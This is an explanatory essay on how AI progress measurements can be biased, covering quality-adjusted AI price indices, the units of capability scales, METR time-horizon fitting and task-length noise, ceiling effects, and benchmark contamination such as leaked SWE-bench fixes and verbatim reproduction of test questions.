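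In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a real example in the price of AI services. A conventional price index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell by only 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms) from January 2025 to July 2026, because the prices of existing models barely moved. Companies mostly released better models at similar prices. A conventional index misses that improvement, much as the Consumer Price Index missed some of the gains from new products.

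Zhu therefore estimated what happened to the price of a given level of capability, with what economists call a hedonic regression:

log price = constant + gradient × capability + month effect

The gradient is the extra price of one more unit of capability. The month effects trace the price of equally capable models over time, and they change from one month to the next by

change in average log price − gradient × change in average capability

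Zhu used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The scale comes from a statistical model much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhu first fitted ten anchor benchmarks with enough scores before and after July 2024, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed and placed everything else relative to them. This keeps newer benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in the anchors affects all the other estimates.

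Zhu then checked whether any of the ten anchor benchmarks work differently for models of different release years, for instance by giving newer models higher scores than their overall capability would predict. Zhu's main preregistered test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, which was impossible for seven of the anchors because they are older than nearly every model in the data. A backup test by calendar year, corrected for ceiling effects, could examine nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too.

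Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. For the 496 models with prices and estimates on both scales, the rankings had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The measured fall in prices changed far more. It also depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's capability:

| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall without the flagged six | Difference (95% interval) |
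|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The falls are in natural logarithms. Under regression calibration, a fall of 0.75 means that prices drop by 53% a year and halve every 11 months, while a fall of 0.35 means that they drop by 30% a year and halve every two years.

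The rate could change so much because the index depends on the distances between models in capability, not just their ranking. Suppose one model costs twice as much as another. If they are one unit of capability apart, a unit is worth a doubling of the price. If they are two units apart, a unit is worth only half as much in logarithms, or a factor of about 1.4. A new model that is one unit better at an unchanged price then counts as a price cut half as large in logarithms.

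In the data, under regression calibration, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.45 standard deviations with all ten anchors and by 1.53 without the six flagged ones. But removing those six lowered the typical gradient from 0.82 to 0.43. With point estimates, the gradient fell over time with all ten anchors but rose without the flagged six.

A trend line of average capability, in standard deviations, would therefore hardly have moved, but a rate derived from the scale fell by more than half under both of these treatments. Zhu's result is a reason for caution when using a capability index in another calculation, such as a forecast of prices or economic effects. It is weaker evidence that the index's own trend is wrong.

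Whether the rate changed also depends on how error is treated. Point estimates take each model's capability as known. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. For plausible values, the treatment specified in advance, Zhu draws 20 possible capabilities for each model and combines the results. Under that treatment the difference is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so the shift is not established. This result may reflect the treatment more than the anchors, because Zhu makes the draws without using prices, which flattens the gradient to about 0.61 of its value with point estimates. But Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data, and added regression calibration only after publishing a first version.

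Zhu's own audit produced the list of suspect anchors, so the refit can't confirm that they are faulty, and the four that remain may be faulty too. The index uses list prices, without discounts, and gives a little-used model as much weight as a popular one. The period is also short. Under plausible values, February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall, and there was no fall from January to July 2026. Still, all six central estimates are at least 4.7 times the roughly 7% that a conventional index records. The conclusion that such an index misses most of the decline is safer than any particular rate.

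The paper's first version also contained a step error like the one described earlier. It estimated the fall at 0.73 a year using data up to August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but the median change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. Ending the period in July lowered the estimate to 0.51.

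### Does capability have a natural unit?

Zhu compared two versions of one scale. Some critics doubt that distances on any capability scale mean much. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* sets out the standard vocabulary for this dispute. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scales by the changes that leave their information intact:

- On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is harmless, so only rankings carry information.
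- On an interval scale, such as Celsius, only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Equal gaps stay equal after a conversion to Fahrenheit.
- On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is real as well, and "twice as much" has a meaning.

The idea of a level error assumes that capability is measured on an interval scale. If capability is only ordinal, nobody can tell whether an error is constant or whether a bend in the trend is real.

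Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this is roughly the situation. For the capability index, Ho and colleagues assume that a benchmark score rises roughly in proportion to capability between the test's floor and its ceiling, and they use an S-curve to smooth the corners at each end. This assumption determines the distances between models on the index. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data as well as the S-curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

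Those two curves give similar distances over most of the range, but other curves may not. If we replace every capability C with 40^C, for example, and adjust the curve to match, every predicted score stays the same but a straight trend becomes exponential. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces the general point to the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who wrote about the statistics of school tests in 1975. The paper also cites the opposing view that log-odds do have a meaning, because one student's odds of answering a type of question correctly can really be twice another's. That is true of the odds, but it doesn't follow that a model with twice the odds is better at mathematics by any particular amount.

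People's impressions don't settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. They suggested that the many releases in between had made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data had distorted the estimates for early models. Lewis thinks the distances are products of the statistical model and sees little reason to have expected them to match people's impressions.

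The zero and unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. But Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the scale is linear, so "in theory" a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope means that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) relies on this when it interprets bends in several capability measures as real.

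One argument for the index is that it agrees with time horizons. At its launch, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, so the recent pace of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, in line with METR's 131 days. But we can't tell from this agreement whether the horizon or its logarithm is the natural unit, and therefore whether progress is exponential or linear.

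Hours look like a better candidate, since they have a true zero and mean something outside the test. In the note for METR quoted earlier, Kwa defends the time horizon because it is intuitive and spans enough orders of magnitude to reveal the rate of improvement. Lewis objects that measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions. If horizons double every six months, the last seven months always add more hours than all the progress before them. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would be a bigger advance over Opus 4.5, at just under five, than Opus 4.5 was over a model with a horizon of zero.

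Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from using the time people take to measure how hard tasks are. Perhaps each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, and a less able person takes longer by a constant factor. Steady gains in AI ability would then appear as exponential growth in hours. Timing less able people would lengthen all the horizons by the same factor, which would shift the level of the trend on a log scale without changing its rate. On this view, the logarithm of time is the right axis, and METR already uses it to fit its trend.

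There is some evidence that difficulty for AI models is linear in the logarithm of human time. *CurveShift* (2026), which studies whether progress has the same shape on easy and hard tasks, relies on an earlier finding of this relationship. But Nguyen and Fithian find a flat stretch in METR's data, where tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's true time horizon from two minutes to 30, almost four doublings, and METR's straight-line method would smooth out the jump. If the flat stretch is real, they argue, METR's figures are still useful as a measure of ability but should not be called time horizons.

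The usefulness of an extra hour of task length also varies. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may take more human work to fix. Hours are still the right unit for forecasting when AI will complete month-long software tasks, but they are only a proxy when forecasting when AI will do half of a company's work, because we don't know how to convert task length into a share of work automated.

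Nobody disputes the unit of money, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. But they also depend on things other than capability, such as prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt new tools. One commenter on Lewis's post observed that Anthropic's revenue, if its trend continued, would match the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Payment for individual tasks is not obviously a better scale. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why. Adjusting prices for quality runs into Zhu's problem again, because the adjustment requires a capability scale with trustworthy distances.

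The objection has limits, and Lewis accepts some of them. Capability is surely closer to linear in the Epoch index than in the index raised to the 250th power, so people know something about the distances between scores. Statements about when a model first passed a given threshold also stay true under any change of unit that keeps scores in the same order. Extrapolations can change, because a straight line in one unit can be a curve in another. In the example at the start of this section, true scores rose from 50% to 90% over four years. If they keep rising by 10 points a year, models will reach 95% in six months. If they keep gaining log-odds at the same average rate, it will take 16 months.

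## Defects of a fixed test that matter only as models improve

An evaluator can keep the same tasks, marking rules and code for six years and still get the rate of progress wrong, because errors in the harder tasks start to matter only when models can complete some of them. For example, errors in the recorded lengths of eight-hour tasks hardly affect the measured horizon of a 2023 model that fails them all, but can badly distort that of a 2026 model that completes half of them.

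In symbols, the bias is now B(c), a function of capability, and capability grows at a rate g. Then

measured rate = g × (1 + B′(c))

where B′(c) is the change in the bias for each extra unit of capability. Suppose a test is accurate for horizons up to four hours, but between four and 16 hours it records each true doubling as one and a half. If the true doubling time is 7 months throughout, the measured one drops to 4.7 months when the best models pass four hours. If the test records doublings correctly again beyond 16 hours, the measured rate returns to normal, but every later horizon is twice too long. A bad stretch causes a trend error while models are crossing it and leaves a level error behind.

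Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data, where two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. The best models are already past it. A curve that allows for this flat stretch predicted results on unseen tasks better than the best straight-line method on all twelve of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 generation, while the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore matters little for the newest models' horizons, but it can still affect the slope of a trend that starts in 2023. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than today's, which checks on a straight-line fit would not detect.

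### Steady progress on a test with a ceiling

For example, suppose the best model's log-odds of success on a task rise by 1.5 every year. If its chance of success starts at 5%, it will be 18% a year later, then 50%, 82% and 95%. Measured as a percentage, progress seems to speed up and then slow down, though ability rises steadily. On an easier task that starts at 50%, the same improvement gives 82%, 95% and 99%, which looks like a slowdown from the start.

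*CurveShift* tests whether this effect explains a pattern in METR's results. The researchers sorted METR's tasks into six bands by human completion time and measured how fast success rates rose in each, separately for models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. Success rose fastest on tasks of one to four minutes in the earlier period and on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes in the later one. AI progress therefore appeared to have shifted toward harder tasks.

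To check, they fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The formula gives each AI model a single ability and each task a fixed difficulty, so it cannot account for newer models being especially good at hard tasks. The table shows the yearly gains in percentage points.

| Human time for the task | Observed, earlier period | Observed, later period | Rasch prediction, later period |
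|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Assuming that a single ability rose over time correctly predicts which band of task lengths had the fastest gains, and it predicts most of the jump on the longest tasks. A test made up only of tasks longer than four hours would have shown progress going from 0.3 to 21 points a year. Rising ability explains 13 of those 21 points without any special improvement on hard tasks, because models had become good enough to reach the steep part of the curve. The predictions are less accurate for other tasks, and for those of one to four minutes the predicted gain is almost twice the observed one. A shift of gains towards harder tasks is therefore weak evidence of a new kind of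 progress, but the comparison doesn't settle whether ability as a whole rose faster after 2024.

### What remains on hard problems

On tasks of more than four hours, observed progress still exceeded the prediction by 8 points a year. METR's data can't show whether the models themselves caused this, because newer models nearly always ran in newer harnesses. The researchers therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer without a harness. People had labelled the problems easy, medium or hard independently of how AI models did on them. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, 350 of them hard.

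The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only.
2. Hold that ability fixed and use it to predict the model's results on the hard problems.
3. Measure how far models released after September 2024 beat the prediction, compared with earlier models.

Newer models' extra gain on hard problems is about 0.40 in log-odds, which raises a typical success rate from 18% to 25%. This estimate assumes that success rises with ability as sharply on hard problems as on easier ones. The researchers had to fix that sharpness in advance because a sharper rise and an extra gain by newer models would look almost the same in the data. Their best estimate of the sharpness on hard problems is 0.83 times that on easier ones, which would increase the extra gain to 0.74. The gain would vanish if the sharpness on hard problems were about 1.22 times that on easier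 ones.

The result may not generalise to other families of models or to longer tasks. Resampling the problems gave a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67, and resampling the models gave 0.09 to 0.60. But the interval included zero when the researchers resampled whole families of models, such as all those from one company. Leaving out OpenAI's models cut the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. The problems were also all of one kind, which takes only short reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that take people days.

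If the extra gain is real, no single capability number can fully describe progress. A trend fitted mainly to easy and medium problems would understate progress on hard ones, even if every score were correct.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen horizons

When a model approaches the end of METR's task suite, at about 30 hours, its fitted success curve has plenty of data from shorter tasks and very little from longer ones. Small choices in the fitting then have large effects on where the curve crosses 50%.

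Until March 3, 2026, METR's code contained a mistake, a regularisation term that penalised the square of β, the steepness of a model's curve. This made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a shallower curve that still fits those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, most of the data are failures on tasks beyond its horizon, so a shallower curve makes the estimate too short. Alexander Barry reports in METR's note on modelling assumptions that the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

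A single line of code had therefore made the trend slightly too steep, even though it treated every model alike. A 20% cut in a time horizon is about a third of a doubling. Before the correction, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. If the excess had built up steadily from zero over three years, the true doubling time would be 136 days. If it had built up over a single year in which the measured doubling time was 131 days, the true figure for that year would be 148. METR recalculated the horizons of both old and new models, so the correction didn't put a step in the published series.

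The standard curve has a related weakness. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even these. In a maximum-likelihood fit, the penalty for a failure is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so it is 6.9 if that probability was 0.1% and only 2.3 if it was 10%. The fit reduces the large penalties by making the whole curve shallower. This lowers the 80% horizon and, for a model near the end of the suite, raises the 50% horizon.

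Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. The imperfect short tasks had always been in the suite, but they mattered only when a model came close to handling its longest tasks. Kwa's note for METR describes the reverse problem, in which better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon because the curve has only two adjustable parameters.

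Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. Some capped the chance of success at 99.5%, some used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and some assumed no particular formula. Opus 4.6's horizon varied across these fits by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%, and the estimates for other models generally changed less. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%.

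To compare the methods, Barry hid one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the hidden results. The best one gave all models the same steepness, but several others did about equally well, so the data don't clearly favour one curve. Using the same steepness for all models makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The two horizons must then have the same doubling time, so a forecaster learns nothing from their agreement.

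Barry stresses that reasonable alternatives to the standard curve mostly stay within METR's confidence intervals. That is reassuring about any one model's horizon but less so about the recent slope. If the standard curve overstates the newest horizons and not the older ones, the slope will be too steep even when each error is well inside its interval.

### Noise in the task lengths

The recorded task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR has no successful human attempt, it uses researchers' estimates, for which the factor is four. METR calculates its intervals as if these lengths were exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%.

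Random noise of this kind still biases the longest horizons, because a disproportionate share of the longest recorded times are overestimates. Suppose 20 tasks really take eight hours and four really take 32. If a quarter of the eight-hour tasks appear twice as long as they are, and a quarter of the 32-hour tasks appear half as long, six tasks will be recorded as 16 hours, and five of them will really be eight-hour tasks. A model that can do eight-hour work will then seem able to do much of the 16-hour work. At shorter lengths, where there are many tasks both just above and just below, the errors come closer to canceling out.

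To reduce the effect of overestimated task lengths, Barry first treated every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and older models' by less. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which suggests that wildly overestimated long tasks aren't the main reason for the long horizons. But the cap can't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

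The second method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded lengths, but anyone can add more and see what happens:

1. Estimate how much noise the lengths already contain. Call this one dose.
2. Add a further λ doses at random, refit the horizons, and repeat this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit a curve to the way the horizon changes as λ increases.
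4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the original dose would be gone.

For the third step Barry used an exponential:

horizon with added noise / recorded horizon = e^(kλ)

Setting λ to −1 multiplies the recorded horizon by e^(−k). For Opus 4.6, the standard fit fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, so removing one dose shortens the horizon by 36% and adding one lengthens it by about 57%.

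The amount of noise Barry added to each task length depended on how that length was obtained. A geometric mean of several human times got less noise than a single time, and a researcher's estimate got the most. Barry added none to METR's very short tasks, which had been timed differently and hardly affect the results.

The adjustment had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, Barry estimates a reduction of 25–40% with the standard curve. The 25% figure comes from fitting the curve to METR's private tasks alone. The results below are for the full suite with four types of curve. The unadjusted figures for the last three are calculated from Barry's adjusted values and percentages.

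| Curve | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, unadjusted | Adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Same steepness for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The adjusted figures are much closer together than the unadjusted ones. Noise makes the curve for a single model too shallow. Using the same steepness for all models largely prevents this, so that method needs little further correction. The reductions from changing the curve and from removing noise therefore overlap, and adding them would count much of the same error twice.

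The uncertainty is very large. When Barry added one full dose of noise, the 95% range for the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ran from zero to a 150% increase. Extrapolating backwards gives a reduction of between zero and 60%. The method also assumes that the trend continues into a region where there can be no data, and it depends on assumptions about the form of the noise. Barry considers neither SIMEX nor the cap conclusive.

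Even so, the central estimate of 36% shows that such an error distorts a trend more when the trend covers less time. For twelve imaginary models evenly spaced over six years, with a measured doubling time of 7 months, reducing only the newest horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time to 7.2 months. If the same models span one year, it lengthens to 8.3 months. The error distorts a comparison of two neighbouring models even more. Between Opus 4.5, at just under five hours, and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose by 1.3 doublings in two and a half months. With Opus 4.6 corrected to 7.6 hours, the rise is only 0.6 doublings, though Opus 4.5 may need some reduction too.

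### Long tasks that nobody has timed

SIMEX deals with errors that vary at random from task to task, but it can't detect an error that all the long tasks share. Checking for a shared error requires human timings, and few long tasks have them. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, six with human timings, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with human timings.

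The accuracy of those 26 estimates is hard to judge, because Barry checked only estimates for tasks that people had also completed. Tasks with only an estimate are ones that nobody attempted or nobody finished, and they may differ from the tasks Barry checked. If people failed because the work was longer than expected, the estimates are too low and the newest horizons are too short. If the estimators overestimated how long large projects take, the newest horizons are too long. Either error could distort the recent rate.

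Overstated times for long tasks distort the recent trend more than the long-run one, which is why Tom Cunningham's warning concerned the apparent acceleration of 2025 and not the long-run slope. If the long tasks really take half as long as recorded, Opus 4.6's horizon is six hours rather than 12, and one measured doubling is false. That doubling would be about 7% of the roughly 14 measured over the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, but more than a quarter of the 3.6 measured between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came out less than a year apart.

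Errors at the easy end become less important over time. GPT-2's horizon depends on a set of very short tasks that Kwa considers lower quality than some easy public benchmarks, but the exact horizon hardly affects the long-run slope. A trend that starts in 2023 doesn't include GPT-2, and Barry found that leaving out the very short tasks changed horizons by less than 10%. Errors at the hard end affect the newest models, which most forecasts start from.

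### Models beyond the range of the suite

The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR as bracketing a model's capabilities between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the upper bound on its capabilities was weak. David Rein of METR wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The confidence intervals below show the bracket failing as models improve. The first three rows are METR's estimates from January 2026, before it corrected the regularisation mistake. The last is the estimate Cotra discussed in March.

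| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The lower end of the range stays at roughly half the estimate because the suite always has many shorter tasks on which to measure a model. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on results at that length. On METR's scale, a ceiling mainly makes the newest points less certain, and the modelling choices that Barry examined mostly raise them.

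On May 8, 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and added its notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has since released a further update, by Kinniment and colleagues. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, the updated suite includes much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

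Adding longer tasks restores the upper bracket, but their lengths are the hardest to check because timing people on week-long work is slow and expensive. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about half a doubling more per year than METR's earlier 131 days. If the recorded task lengths were accurate at the start of a year, but errors in the newest ones made horizons 45% too long by the end, those errors would produce the whole difference. A 45% error is smaller than the correction SIMEX suggested for Opus 4.6, so an apparent speed-up of this size needs support from evidence that doesn't depend on the lengths of the longest tasks.

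## Contamination that grows over time

The questions in a public test can stay the same for years while more and more copies of them enter the data that companies use to train new models. This contamination can make progress look too fast or too slow, depending on how much each generation of models has memorised.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions, and would solve a fraction p of the test without them. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, then

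score = c + (1 − c) × p

The table applies this to models whose true success rate rises from 20% to 60%.

| Share memorised | Earlier model's score | Later model's score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 20% throughout | 36% | 68% | 32 points |
| 10%, rising to 20% | 28% | 68% | 40 points |
| None at first, rising to 20% | 20% | 68% | 48 points |

Memorised answers help only on questions that the model would otherwise have missed, so they add c × (1 − p) to the score. A constant 20% leak adds 16 points to the weaker model's score and only 8 to the stronger one's. So a steady leak isn't a level error. It makes the gain look a fifth too small in percentage points and 26% too small in log-odds. A leak that grows from nothing to 20% makes the gain look about a fifth too large in either unit. In general,

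measured gain = (1 − c₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (c₂ − c₁)(1 − p₂)

where 1 marks the earlier model and 2 the later one. The first term is the true gain, shrunk by the leak that was already there. The second is what newly memorised questions add. When the share rises from 10% to 20%, the two effects happen to cancel out in this example.

The leaked questions may also be easier than average. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this is likely, because specialists write the hardest questions in controlled settings and those questions circulate less. If the stronger model would have solved 80% of the leaked questions anyway, a 20% leak adds 4 points to its score instead of 8.

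### Exposure depends on the age of the test

A model can't memorise a test that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. After publication, copies and worked solutions accumulate on the web. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a multilingual language test, warns that the risk of contamination compounds as a benchmark ages. The risk depends on the gap between the test's publication and the end of the model's training data. For a fixed public test, the newest models have the longest gap.

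Suppose the memorised share is zero in the year of publication and grows by 5 points a year, while the true success rate starts at 20% and rises by 10 points a year. The scores from publication to year four are 20%, 33.5%, 46%, 57.5% and 68%. Memorisation exaggerates progress by less each year, because stronger models have fewer questions that they can answer only from memory. The yearly gains fall from 13.5 points to 10.5, so steady progress also appears to be slowing down.

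Replacing the test regularly avoids most of this. If evaluators write a new test every year, and make it hard enough that the best models always start at about the same score, then each generation of models takes a test of the same age. Both c and p stay roughly constant, and so does the error.

A test can be more exposed than its publication date suggests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for the entries of common benchmarks. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, but 16% of its entries were already in a collection that ends in 2022, presumably because the questions came from older material. The date of the training data is also only a rough guide to exposure. The share of exposed entries in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, was about 17 times higher in the 2022 collection than in one from 2020. But a single web crawl from January 2025 contained less of most benchmarks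 than the 2022 collection did, probably because the 2022 collection is larger and draws on a decade of crawls.

Tests built from recent material instead handicap old models. A programming task written in 2026 may require a version of a library that didn't exist when a 2023 model finished training. If a fifth of the questions depend on such material, an old model that would otherwise score 20% gets 16%. A new model that knows the material still gets 60%, so the gain looks like 44 points instead of 40. Testing each model on material from its own time would keep the handicap about the same for all.

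This also complicates a common check for contamination. As *Test of Time* (2025) describes it, researchers compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A drop after the cutoff may mean that the model had memorised the older questions, or that the newer ones depend on things it could not have learned.

### Leaked fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 problems come from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects, where anyone can read the fixes. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the fixes each model had likely seen. They first asked the model to complete distinctive snippets from a project's code, since many exact completions suggest that the project was in the training data. Then they checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff.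 If both tests were positive, they flagged the problem and recalculated the score without it.

The leak model gives a rough estimate of how much each model had memorised. If p is the score on unflagged problems, the memorised share is (score − p)/(1 − p). The scores below are for the best leaderboard entry using each model, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model and release date | All 500 problems | Unflagged problems | Implied share memorised |
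|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47% | 33% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5, June 2024 | 63% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 77% | 70% | 22% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 79% | 75% | 16% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 72% | 64% | 21% |

Removing the flagged problems cuts GPT-4's score by 42.5% of its original value, but Doubao-Seed's by only 5.2%. Wu and colleagues take the smaller cut as a sign that newer models generalise better. That is probably true, but a constant leak would produce much the same difference. In the example with a constant 20% leak, memorised answers supply 44% of the weaker model's score and 12% of the stronger one's.

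From GPT-4 to Claude 4, the reported gain is 54 points, and the gain on unflagged problems is 57. If the leak distorted the gain over that period, it seems to have made progress look slightly too slow. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, when the implied share doubled, the reported gain is 25 points and the gain on unflagged problems is 20, as expected from a growing leak. Each model has only 130 to 175 unflagged problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

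The implied shares are probably too high, because the unflagged problems are harder than the rest. Reweighting the unflagged problems to match the difficulty of the full test lowers the share to about 9% for GPT-4 and 11% for Claude 4. A flag shows that a model probably had access to a fix, but not that it remembers the fix. GPT-4 solved only 22% of the test, although Wu and colleagues flagged 74% of the test for that model.

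In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because problems had leaked into training data and partly because some tests were faulty. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details they could only know from training. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so once when given little more than the problem's ID number.

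These examples prove that the models had seen some of the test. They don't show how many points the leaks added, or that exposure had grown, since OpenAI didn't probe older models in the same way. The better evidence about scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

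Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the test, and the best reported score had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so the similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence. But leaks that add a few points could account for much of the recent gain, though only a small part of the 50-point rise since 2023.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because leaks were rarer there and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

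### Verbatim leaks

The clearest sign of a leak is a model that writes out test questions that aren't in its prompt. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four recent base models, which have only learned to continue text. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to produce the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and one copied a spelling mistake from the original.

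Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. Both models are recent, so this is a difference between companies rather than between years. It can still distort a trend that tracks the best score. If a careless developer takes the lead from a careful one, the trend line jumps, much as it would after a change of procedure.

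Qin and colleagues also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85 to 69, moving it from first to last of the four models. But this score is a lower limit on ability, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the questions remain eligible for credit, so the model solved roughly 86% of those it hadn't reproduced. It may have memorised some of those too, without reproducing them during the check.

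The adjusted score would make a poor trend line because it falls as the leak grows, even if ability stays the same. In the leak model, it equals (1 − c) × p. If c rises from zero to 20% while the true success rate rises from 20% to 60%, the adjusted score rises from 20% to only 48%. The true gain is 40 points, so the adjusted gain of 28 is 12 points too small, while the unadjusted gain of 48 is only 8 points too large. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − c would recover the true rate, provided the check found every memorised question and those questions were typical of the test.

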